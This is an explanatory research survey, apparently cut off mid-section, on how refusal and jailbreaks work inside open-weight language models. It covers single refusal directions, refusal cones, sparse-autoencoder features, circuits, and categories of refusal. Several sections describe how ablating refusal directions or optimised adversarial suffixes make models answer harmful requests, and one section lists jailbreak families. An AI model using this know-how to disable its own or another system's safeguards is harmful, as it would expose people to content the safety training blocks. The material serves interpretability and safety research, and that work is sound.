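# How refusal and jailbreaks work differently inside language models from one prompt to another

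## How refusal is studied inside a model, and the single-direction finding

A chat model refuses a request when it declines to answer it. Developers train models to refuse requests they consider harmful. They do this during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway.

Refusals look much alike from the outside. A model will refuse a request for malware and a request for a stranger's home address with roughly the same apology. Successful jailbreaks look alike too, because they all end with an answer, whether the attacker wrapped the request in a role-play or added a string of gibberish to the end. These similar outputs don't show whether the same thing happened inside the model each time. Perhaps every harmful request triggers one common signal, and every successful jailbreak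 suppresses it. Or there may be several signals and several ways around them.

A defence that monitors one internal signal, or trains the model to strengthen it, protects against every jailbreak only if every jailbreak has to get past that signal.

Researchers can study how refusal works in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by recording the numbers inside the network as it runs and changing them partway through. Outsiders can't do this with closed commercial models, so most of the published evidence comes from open ones.

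### The residual stream and where to read it

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, called the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Each head and MLP computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so the stream is a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

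Most of the methods here are possible because the model builds its internal state by adding to a running total. If refusal depends on some quantity in that total, a researcher can average the quantity over many prompts, and can subtract it or add more of it without changing the rest.

The choice of which token to read also matters. A chat template puts special markers around each request to show where the user's turn ends and where the answer should begin. The markers between the request and the answer are called post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request and come after it, so any difference in their activations from one prompt to the next must have come from the request through attention. This makes them a good place to look for a refusal direction, but the best token to use varies by model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026)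 got their best refusal directions at the last position in one model, the fourth from last in another and the eighth from last in a third. "The refusal direction" in two different papers may well come from different token positions.

### Directions, and what researchers do with them

Most work on refusal looks for directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of the vector's coordinates, and a common hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept by how far the residual stream extends along one of them. The usual way to find a direction is the difference of means:

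$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream for prompt $x$ at one chosen layer and position, and $A$ and $B$ are two sets of prompts. The subtraction cancels what the sets have in common and leaves their average difference.

So the meaning of $r$ depends on the choice of prompt sets. Many researchers contrast harmful requests with harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which deals with multiple-choice questions, contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. These comparisons differ because models refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by giving every refused prompt its own control, a near copy without the thing that triggers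 the refusal. They built 213 groups of four prompts. Each group has one request that the model can't answer for lack of knowledge (such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist), one that it shouldn't answer (the number of a real private person), and an answerable control for each.

Researchers compare two directions by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0, so even a modest value is unlikely to be chance. Raw activations, however, have high cosines whenever the prompts share a format, whatever the model does with them. Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.90 to 0.98 between the activations of their two kinds of refused prompt, but the answered controls scored even higher, at 0.92 to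 0.99. Researchers therefore compare differences between activations instead.

A direction found this way is only a correlation until somebody intervenes on it. Ablation removes it. With $\hat r$ as $r$ scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r$$

The term in brackets is how far $h$ extends along $\hat r$, and the formula subtracts that much of $\hat r$ from $h$. If $h$ is (3, 4) and $\hat r$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way.

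If refusals stop after ablation, the model needed that direction to refuse, and if they appear after steering, the direction is enough to cause them. Steering gives weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because strong enough steering can put the activations in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that learns to predict a label such as "refused" from the model's activations without changing them. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it.

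### Features and circuits

The difference of means is a blunt average, and it can easily blend several things into one arrow. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to pull them apart. As *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) sets out in its study of refusal, an SAE is a second, small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large stock of components of which only a few are active at a time:

$$\hat h = W_{dec}\, f(W_{enc}\, h)$$

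The encoder $W_{enc}$ and the function $f$ produce a long list of values, most of them zero. Each nonzero value activates one SAE feature, and the decoder $W_{dec}$ adds the active features together to form $\hat h$. To test whether a set of features drives refusal, a researcher sets their values to zero, passes the rebuilt vector to the rest of the model and checks whether the model still refuses. Because $\hat h$ only approximates $h$, replacing $h$ with it disturbs the model slightly even when no features are set to zero.

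Circuits describe which parts of the model write directions and features into the residual stream and which parts act on them. In the basic experiment, activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's output from the first run into the second, and see what changes. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used patching to test whether the attention heads that pick out harmful content feed the heads that write toward refusal. In five of six models, swapping only the first group's output between paired harmful and neutral prompts changed what the second group wrote. The swap accounted for roughly 20 to 35% of the gap between the harmful and neutral runs in one direction and 39 to 71% in the other. Everything upstream stayed fixed, so an earlier common cause can't explain the change.

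*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a different patching experiment, which suggests that refusal does not sit in a handful of heads. The experiment swapped single heads at the last token and used a stricter measure, whether the refusal flipped to an answer. The most effective heads flipped 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests. None of the 15 heads flipped any of the 10 refusals of harmful requests, though that is a small sample. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a group of heads can pass a measurable signal to another group while no single head decides the outcome.

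Patching every connection one at a time takes too long in a large model, so researchers estimate the effects. Cheng and colleagues counted 8,790 connections in the part of the smallest model that they studied and 195,865 in the largest. For each one they computed an attribution score, which multiplies the change in the upstream component's output by the gradient of the result, averaged over ten steps between one run and the other. They then assembled the highest-scoring connections into a circuit and checked its faithfulness:

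$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the next token of one behaviour over that of the other, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit's connections active, and $\emptyset$ is the model with none of them active. A value of 1 means the circuit does everything the full model does. Between 8 and 11% of the connections were enough to reach 0.85, and the remaining connections recovered almost nothing. However, the circuits trace how a refusal vector takes effect after a researcher has added or subtracted it, which is a rather artificial case. They don't show how a harmful prompt produces the signal.

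### The main jailbreak families

Attackers have no view of any of this machinery when they write a prompt by hand, and the standard groupings of jailbreaks follow the attacker's technique. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged earlier lists into seven families, and tested the scheme on 1,364 conversations in which 48 students tried to break an Italian model:

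- Impersonation and fiction: the attacker has the model play a character, or sets the request inside a story, a game or a supposed research project.
- Privilege escalation: the prompt claims administrator rights, or claims that the model's restrictions are already off.
- Persuasion: the attacker leans on authority, emotion, urgency or plain insistence, as one would with a person.
- Cognitive overload: the request arrives in fragments, or among distracting tasks, or deep inside a very long prompt.
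- Encoding and obfuscation: misspellings, codes or rewording change the surface of the request until it no longer resembles what the model met in safety training.
- Goal conflict: the prompt gives the model a second objective that pulls against refusing.
- Data poisoning: the attacker plants corrupt material in what the model learns or works from.

Giarrusso and colleagues concentrate on prompts that people write by hand. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, covers some families that this leaves out or treats as a side issue:

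- Optimised attacks use signals from the model itself, such as token probabilities or gradients, to search for an input that works. The best-known product is the adversarial suffix, a run of seemingly random text after the request.
- Model-written attacks have another language model draft and refine the prompt.
- Multi-turn attacks build up to the request over several messages, each of which looks innocent.
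- Flaw-based attacks go for a weakness of one particular model, such as poor handling of some languages.

Real attacks mix these freely, and Giarrusso and colleagues had to label their conversations for combinations. Their "mechanism-oriented" families are based on linguistic and strategic mechanisms, so two prompts from one family may not do the same thing to the residual stream, and prompts from different families may not do different things. Still, there is some reason to expect differences between families. Wei and colleagues (2023), on whom Giarrusso and colleagues draw, distinguished jailbreaks that make a model's objectives conflict from those that put a request outside the range of its safety training. A model might well detect the harm in the first case but not in the second.

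### The single-direction study

The work that shaped this research began in the winter of 2023–24, when a small team in a research training programme used patching, described above, to look for the circuit behind refusal. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team's April 2024 post, reports that they found rough outlines of a circuit but struggled to learn much from them. They guessed that this was because fine-tuning mostly nudges activations toward regions that already trigger some behaviour, rather than building new circuits. So they began studying features, which are a higher level of description than components.

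The new hypothesis was that refusal passes through a bottleneck. Somewhere in the middle layers, harmful requests with different vocabulary and topics would all produce one feature that amounts to "should refuse", and everything after that would depend on this feature. If this is right, erasing the feature should block refusal, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They tested the idea on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

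The harmful prompts came from public collections that researchers use to test safety training, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Cheng and colleagues, who followed the same method, used only 128 prompts of each kind to compute directions and another 32 of each for validation. The difference of means gives one candidate direction for each pair of layer and post-instruction position, so a model with 30 layers and five such positions yields 150 candidates. The team tested the candidates on held-out harmful requests and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals the most.

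The ablation test removed the chosen direction at every layer and token position, so that no component could write it back in. Each model then received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that covers ten kinds of harm, from fraud to physical violence. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these requests, but after ablation the refusal rate fell sharply across model families and sizes.

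Each answer received two scores because either one alone would mislead. The refusal score only checks for stock phrases of apology, so nonsense from a broken model would count as compliance. The safety score uses a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to detect harmful content. The ablated models did produce such content, so they hadn't merely stopped apologising.

For the opposite test, the team left the model intact and raised the direction, at a single layer, to its average level on harmful requests. In the post's version of the experiment, they did this for 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, and models that normally answer such instructions began to refuse them. One refused a request for five books about machine learning as unethical. The team called this result unsurprising because Zou and colleagues (2023) had already used a harmfulness direction to raise another model's refusals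 of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. The result may deserve a bit more credit, because in the post's experiments the team had picked the direction only for how well it stopped refusals and had not tuned it to cause them.

The evidence seems solid that one direction is necessary for most refusals in these models and enough to cause them. The recipe has also worked in newer small models. Cheng and colleagues used it to steer three of them, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* checked that its direction had the expected effects in two.

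The experiment can't show that no other direction would work, because the procedure selects one direction per model however many candidates would have worked. The post also argues for a single direction on the grounds that, in the middle and late layers, the main axis of variation in the activations is enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. But when a set of prompts consists of two contrasting groups, the difference between them tends to be the main axis. Smaller differences among the harmful prompts, such as between a privacy request and a weapons request, could lie along other axes and still matter.

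The team claimed less than the title may suggest. They allowed that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, or something with no name, and they didn't know how the model computes it from the text of a request. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) has since partly explained that computation. MLPs write toward the refusal direction about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones, while several attention heads write toward it on harmful prompts and drop to zero or below on harmless ones. Attention therefore accounts for most of the difference along this direction between one prompt and another.

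Later studies have built on the 2024 single-direction result and complicated it. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, one group found cones of directions that can each control refusal, and another separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

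Even if the single-direction finding is correct, it only partly explains how refusal and jailbreaks differ between two prompts. If all refusals pass through one bottleneck, two refused prompts share that point but may reach it through different attention heads. Two jailbreaks may both leave activation along the refusal direction low, one because the model never detected the harm and the other because something later cancelled the signal.

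### Four tests of "the same mechanism"

When researchers claim that two kinds of refusal, or two kinds of jailbreak, share a mechanism, they can mean at least four things, each measured in a different way.

The easiest comparison is geometric. Researchers compute a direction for each group of prompts and take the cosine between the directions. Because this involves no intervention on the model, it can't show whether the model uses either direction, even when the two are close together. The cosine also depends on the layer and the choice of controls.

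A stricter test is to find a direction or a set of features on one group of prompts, remove or add it on the other, and see whether behaviour changes in the same way. If it does, that is causal evidence, but perhaps only about one point the two groups share. If every refusal goes through a common stage late in the model, ablating that stage will stop them all, however different the earlier steps were.

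Another test is whether a probe trained on the first group works on the second without retraining. It should also be run in reverse, because the two results may differ. A probe's success shows what information is present. Zou and colleagues found directions that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* notes that these directions continued to do so after jailbreak suffixes had lowered the refusal rate.

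The last test is whether the groups share components. Researchers can find a circuit for each group and measure what share of the smaller circuit's connections also appears in the larger one. Overlap alone can be misleading because some components take part in nearly everything a model does. A better test is to measure how faithfully one group's circuit reproduces the other group's behaviour, compared with a random circuit.

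All four methods are easier to apply to groups of prompts than to single prompts. A difference of means needs a few dozen examples on each side, so it can't produce a direction from one prompt. Researchers can still project a single prompt's activations onto a direction computed from other prompts, and they can calculate attribution scores for each model component on that prompt.

A pair of prompts can pass one of these tests and fail another, and an example with made-up numbers shows how. Take the two phone-number requests from earlier, one about a person who doesn't exist and one about a real private person, each with its answered control. Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates, with these values:

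| | Answered control | Refused request | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person doesn't exist | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Real private person | (1, 0) | (1.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The two shifts have a cosine of 0.8, so they easily pass the geometric test. A probe trained on the first row will put its boundary halfway, at 0.5 on the first coordinate, and both prompts in the second row lie above that. The probe therefore labels both the refused request and its answered control as refused, which is no better than chance. The difference of means subtracted the second row's higher starting point, but the probe did not. Erasing the first coordinate makes the first row's two prompts identical, while the second row's still differ by 0.6 on the other coordinate. Whether the model still refuses the second request depends on which coordinates its later layers use.

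Real models show this sort of split. In six models, Son and colleagues found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals, measured at the layer where the two agreed best. Judged by the cosines alone, the two kinds of refusal would look like one mechanism, but probes transferred unevenly between them. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge prompts with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, about as well as it classified safety prompts, while one trained on knowledge refusals reached only 0.58 to 0.63 on safety prompts, where chance is 0.5. Steering carried over to some extent. Adding either direction generally raised refusals on both sorts of control prompt, strongly in the Llama model and much less in the Gemma model.

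Cheng and colleagues found the reverse, that refusal vectors with low cosine similarity can work through mostly the same circuits. They made vectors for the same layer in three ways, by the difference of means and by two kinds of training. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and each vector worked nearly as well through another's circuit as through its own. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. These comparisons are between vectors, not prompts, but comparing prompts by cosine can mislead in the same way. The cosines are probably low because they count all of a vector's coordinates, most of which have very little effect. Cheng and colleagues could set 85 to 96% of a vector's coordinates to zero and keep most of its effect, and the three vectors shared a small set of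 the coordinates that mattered.

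## Several directions that each control refusal

The single-direction study kept one direction per model, though others might also have worked. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for more and found regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusals. The finding is better supported than the conclusion, because many directions can affect the same mechanism.

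### Searching for a direction by gradient

The difference of means picks up everything that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, whether or not it relates to refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues instead specified what a refusal direction should do and searched for a vector that does it. Adding more of the direction should make refusal steadily more likely. Ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, without changing its answers to harmless requests.

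The search leaves the model's parameters alone and starts from a random vector $r$. At each step it computes a loss, a number that falls as $r$ gets closer to meeting the requirements:

$$L(r) = w_1 L_{ablation} + w_2 L_{addition} + w_3 L_{retain}$$

- The ablation loss comes from running the model on harmful requests with $r$ removed. It is high when the model gives a low probability to a prepared answer.
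- The addition loss comes from harmless requests with $r$ added, and is high when the model gives a low probability to a prepared refusal.
- The retain loss compares the model's next-token probabilities on harmless requests with and without $r$. It is zero if the ablation changes nothing.

The weights $w$ set how much each loss counts toward the total. Each step of the search computes how the total would change with each coordinate of $r$, moves $r$ slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and rescales $r$ to length 1.

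Both of the first two losses matter. In Llama 3 8B, ablating a direction trained only to cause refusals stopped the model from refusing about 20% of harmful requests, compared with over 80% for a direction trained with both losses. So a direction can be good at causing refusals even though the model hardly relies on it for the refusals it produces on its own.

The choice of target answers and refusals weakens the case for distinct mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues generated them with each model itself while ablating or adding its difference-of-means direction. The targets therefore suit the model's own phrasing, but every new direction learns to reproduce the effects of the difference-of-means direction. The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest that more varied targets might reveal further mechanisms.

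The search covered seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. On JailbreakBench, ablating the new directions worked about as well as ablating the difference of means, and attack success rates differed by at most 2.3 points. Subtracting the new direction worked better than subtracting the difference of means in five of the seven models, by up to 10 points, even though the search had not trained for subtraction.

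Ablating the new directions also lowered models' scores less on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The drop was 40% smaller on average than with the difference of means. In the smallest Gemma model, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 with the difference of means and to 51.4 with the new direction. Presumably the difference of means includes something besides refusal, and the retain loss removes part of it.

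### Refusal cones

To find out whether refusal has more than one direction, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for several at once. They looked for $N$ perpendicular vectors of length 1, the basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, such that every positive combination of them also controls refusal:

$$R_N = \{\, c_1 b_1 + \dots + c_N b_N \;:\; c_i \ge 0 \,\}$$

with the zero vector left out. They call this set a refusal cone. With two basis vectors it is the quarter of a plane that lies between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients can't be negative, because a negative one would subtract a refusal direction and work against the others.

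The search computes its losses on random directions from inside the cone, because two directions can each work while a mixture of them does not. It also computes them on the basis vectors, which lie at the edges of the cone and tend to fail first. After each step, it makes the basis vectors perpendicular again.

Wollschläger and colleagues then drew 256 directions from each finished cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but some directions in these cones worked less well than others. In the smallest Gemma model, the weakest directions lost much of their effect at five dimensions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the weakest directions lost effect as the dimension rose, and this happened faster in smaller models. They suggest that larger models have more room for higher-dimensional cones, since the largest of these Qwen models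 has 5,120 coordinates in its residual stream and the smallest has 1,536. Causing refusals was easier than stopping them, and most directions could still cause refusals in cones where ablation had begun to fail.

The geometric test of "the same mechanism" works poorly for a cone of two or more dimensions. The cone's basis vectors have a cosine of exactly 0 with each other, so they count as unrelated under the test, even though each one controls refusal.

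Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether different directions in a cone matter for different prompts, using the smallest Gemma model. For each harmful prompt, they ablated several directions from the four-dimensional cone, one at a time, and counted the best result. For comparison, they ablated one fixed direction and randomly sampled the same number of answers. Varying the direction succeeded more often when there were few tries, but the advantage disappeared with many. This is some evidence that the most useful direction varies from prompt to prompt, though the variation can't be very large if random sampling makes up for it.

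Later work also shows that one direction often can't account for refusals, though the directions it finds are less equal than those in a cone. *SOM Directions Are Better than One* (Piras, Mura and colleagues, 2026) found that several closely related directions affect refusal more than a single one does. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) compared the cone search with a quicker method in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In the larger Qwen3 models, removing one direction left most refusals in place, regardless of how that direction was found.

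Winninger also found that the first direction accounted for most of the effect. Removing only the later ones had much less effect, and adding them to harmless requests caused few refusals or produced nonsense. By the definition above, such directions don't form a refusal cone, since every direction in a cone has to cause refusals as well as stop them. Winninger allows that mistakes in the implementation could explain the mismatch. Another possible explanation is that some directions in these models support refusal but can't start it.

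### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, subtracting the part of the residual stream along $a$ leaves the part along $b$ unchanged at that layer. But later layers take the changed stream as input, so the subtraction may alter what they add along $b$.

Suppose the residual stream is at (3, 1), and the next MLP adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving (3, 2.5). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before the MLP, the MLP adds nothing and the second coordinate stays at 1. Ablating the first coordinate therefore cuts the second by more than half, even though the two are perpendicular.

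Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, ablated one of the two, and measured how strongly the other appeared at the last token on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either direction weakened the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $a$ and $b$ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer considered:

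$$\cos(h, a) = \cos(h_{-b},\, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h, b) = \cos(h_{-a},\, b)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream in the normal run, and $h_{-b}$ is the stream after ablating $b$ at that layer and all earlier ones. To find such pairs, they added a fourth loss that penalises any change in these cosines. It covers the first 90% of layers, because applying it closer to the output constrained the model's answers too much.

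The search succeeded, but its results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the most effective one. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference of means and of every direction already found. Each direction still stopped refusals far more often than a random vector did, but later directions were less effective.

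Wollschläger and colleagues cite two further results as evidence that these are separate mechanisms. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating several independent directions together stopped more refusals than ablating one, and ablating four or more stopped more than ablating the difference-of-means direction. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement.

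They also tested whether a prompt can affect an independent direction. An automated search looked for adversarial suffixes that both weakened the direction and got the model to answer. The suffixes did weaken it, so text can evidently affect it, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But because the search pursued both goals, the suffixes may owe part of their success to other changes, and ordinary jailbreaks may never affect this direction.

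### Redundant features and layers

If several directions each control refusal, the others might compensate when one is removed. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* reports something similar among SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, the study searched for a small set of features whose ablation turned the refusal into an answer. The search succeeded on about 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma.

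Many of the features in these sets, 77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma, had a value of zero on the prompts where they seemed to matter. Ablation sets a feature to zero, so ablating these should have had no effect. Yet leaving them out of the ablation reduced the number of jailbreaks from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama and from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma. The study concludes that ablating the active features switches the inactive ones on, and that these then help to restore the refusal. As a control, ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

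In Llama, most of the silent features that switched on did so at the marker that opens the text. Attention doesn't carry information backwards, so features at that marker can't serve as a backup detector of harmful requests, though they could make the model more likely to refuse in general. In Gemma, setting such features to high values at the opening marker made the model call meditation harmful, and even higher values made it refuse to discuss meditation. Gemma's silent features also switched on at a wider range of tokens, so some of them could be responding to the request.

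The exact feature counts deserve little weight because, according to a finding the study cites, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

The evidence for redundancy across layers is weaker. A small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, from a short course project posted to a forum in 2026, compared three ablations on 100 harmful requests. The first removed the best layer's direction everywhere, the second removed each layer's own direction, and the third did the same as the second but skipped the best layer. All three succeeded on 97 or 98% of the requests. The post's conclusion is that no single layer is necessary. However, the experiment covered only one model, relied on keywords for scoring, and has not been reviewed. The design is also a weak test of redundancy, because a signal left untouched at one layer reaches the next,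 where the ablation can still remove it. The third ablation could therefore succeed even if only one signal carried refusal.

### How one direction can control refusals with many sources

Several sources can each trigger refusal through a single controlling direction. In a toy model with invented numbers, two separate routes write to one shared direction. Route A adds 4 when a request concerns weapons, and route B adds 3 when it concerns someone's private details. Later layers read only the total along that direction, and the model refuses if the total is above 2.

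| Toy example | Intact model | Route A ablated | Shared direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons request | 4, refuses | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Privacy request | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers |
| Request for both | 7, refuses | 3, refuses | 0, answers |

A researcher who ablates only the shared direction sees every refusal stop and may conclude that refusal has one mechanism. Another who ablates route A finds that it affects some requests but not others. Both results are correct, because the first researcher intervened after the routes meet and the second intervened before. A jailbreak that hides the weapon from route A would still leave the model refusing the privacy request, while a jailbreak that pushes the total down would work on all three requests.

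Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested how closely a real model matches this picture. At a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they measured the refusal coordinate, which is how far the residual stream extends along the refusal direction. They then erased the direction throughout the model and looked for connections before that layer that would restore the coordinate if kept at their normal values. A connected graph of 699 of the 260,956 candidate connections (about 0.27%) restored 98.8% of the coordinate on 64 new prompts. Corrupting only those 699 connections removed 93.9% of it.

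In a separate experiment, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ablated the 3,000 connections with the highest attribution scores, a different set from the 699, and measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt. Log-odds above 0 mean that the model is more likely to refuse than not. The ablation lowered them from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating random sets of the same size barely changed them. The researchers then kept the 3,000 connections ablated and restored a single number at each prompt token, the refusal coordinate at the middle layer. This raised the log-odds to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

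This strongly supports a bottleneck, since almost everything these connections contributed to refusal passed through one coordinate. But Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu describe the result as "not a claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional". The result applies to one model, to damage done by ablating particular connections, and to a score taken before the model generates any text.

The choice of connections also favours the result. Their scores reflect how much they contribute to the refusal coordinate, so ablating them mostly disrupts that coordinate, and restoring the coordinate should undo most of the disruption. The same study includes a harder test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This test replaced one coordinate with its value from a run under the opposite instruction. The swap removed only 30% of the difference between the two instructions,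 even though steering along the sycophancy direction changed behaviour strongly. The study has no matching swap for refusal, so we can't infer from the 94.2% how much of the difference between an ordinary harmful prompt and a harmless one passes through the refusal coordinate.

The 699 connections also can't show whether two prompts take the same route, because the scores and the tests pool many harmful prompts. A small graph could easily contain separate routes for prompts about weapons and prompts about privacy, as the toy model does.

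### Several mechanisms or several handles

The lay summary of *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* may go too far in calling the independent directions "mechanistically independent refusal pathways", as a second toy example suggests. In this example, the residual stream has two coordinates, and the model refuses whenever their sum is above 5. A harmful request puts the stream at (3, 3), for a sum of 6, and a harmless one leaves it at (0, 0).

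Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 3), and ablating the second leaves (3, 0). The model answers in both cases. Ablating any direction between the two leaves a sum of 3 or less, so the model answers then too. Adding 6 units of any of these directions to the harmless request causes a refusal. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a refusal cone. Ablating one basis vector also leaves the other coordinate at 3, but the pair still fails the strict test of representational independence, because ablation shortens such a small vector considerably and that changes the cosines. If the stream had thousands of other coordinates that play no part in refusal, ablation would hardly change its length, and the pair would come very close to passing. Yet all the directions in the cone affect a single decision, which the model makes by comparing one sum with one threshold.

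The same model accounts for the gain from ablating several directions together. It still refuses a more blatant request at (6, 6) after losing either coordinate, because the remaining sum of 6 is above the threshold of 5, but it doesn't refuse after losing both. Additive gains therefore don't show whether the directions are separate mechanisms or contributions to one sum.

A cone's directions may not belong to fully separate mechanisms. If two mechanisms both responded to a request and each could produce a refusal alone, the model would still refuse after one was ablated. But ablating a single direction from a cone stops refusals. In those cases, whatever remains was not enough to cause a refusal, which fits contributions to a shared sum better than parallel systems.

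The general point has a mathematical form. If $J$ is the matrix that gives the approximate change in the model's output for a small change in the residual stream, and $u$ is a vector with $Ju = 0$, then steering with $v + u$ has the same effect as steering with $v$:

$$J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv$$

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this to argue that behaviour alone can't identify which direction the model uses. They tested traits such as formality and sentiment, not refusal. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on the output. The pair at −0.54 is a little suspicious, since vectors that point in partly opposite directions might have similar effects only because neither does much. The algebra doesn't depend on that experiment, though it holds only for small changes.

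For refusal itself, the circuits that Cheng and colleagues traced are the best evidence that several directions can act through one pathway, since three different refusal vectors worked through nearly the same connections. The vectors act mainly by changing what attention heads pass on rather than which tokens the heads attend to. Freezing every head's attention pattern reduced the steering effect by only about 9%. In the smallest model, one head promoted words like "forbidden" in response to all three vectors. Another promoted harm-related words for two of the vectors but not the third, so the pathways aren't identical. However, Cheng and colleagues applied all the vectors they compared at the same layer of each model, and they did not trace the basis vectors of a cone.

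Some directions do more than influence a shared decision about whether to refuse. Son and colleagues found that their directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals also changed the reason the model gave for refusing.

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are a better candidate for having two separate controls on refusal, the activations and the written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering such a model away from refusal works less well when its chain of thought is held fixed than when the model can rewrite it under the steering. To measure the influence of the written reasoning alone, the experiment also took a chain of thought written under steering and gave it back to the model with the steering switched off. On 100 harmful requests that the models normally refused, both the activations and the written reasoning affected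 whether they still refused.

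## How refusals differ by kind of request

Models decline many requests for reasons unrelated to harm. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and it may ask for more detail when a question is too vague. These replies could pass through the same bottleneck as safety refusals, or the two could share little beyond an apologetic tone.

### Eleven refusal directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares the directions for 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks:

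- Safety and content policy (six sets): general harmful requests, a second collection of unsafe requests, hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and advice that calls for a qualified professional.
- Missing capabilities (two sets): tasks that the model can't perform, and questions that treat it as a person with a body or a past.
- Underspecified requests (two sets): requests that leave out something essential, and requests too indeterminate to answer.
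- Over-refusal (one set): prompts from XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that resemble them.

The study covers Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each set of prompts, the researchers computed a direction as the difference of means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. All the sets except XSTest share one pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between those ten directions come from the prompts that the model should decline.

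In Gemma, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with crime and hate speech the closest pair. The published cosines average 0.71 among the safety and content-policy sets (counting XSTest), 0.64 among the other four sets, and 0.42 between the two groups. Sampling noise can't explain gaps this large, since fresh samples of 32 prompts from a single category gave directions with cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99.

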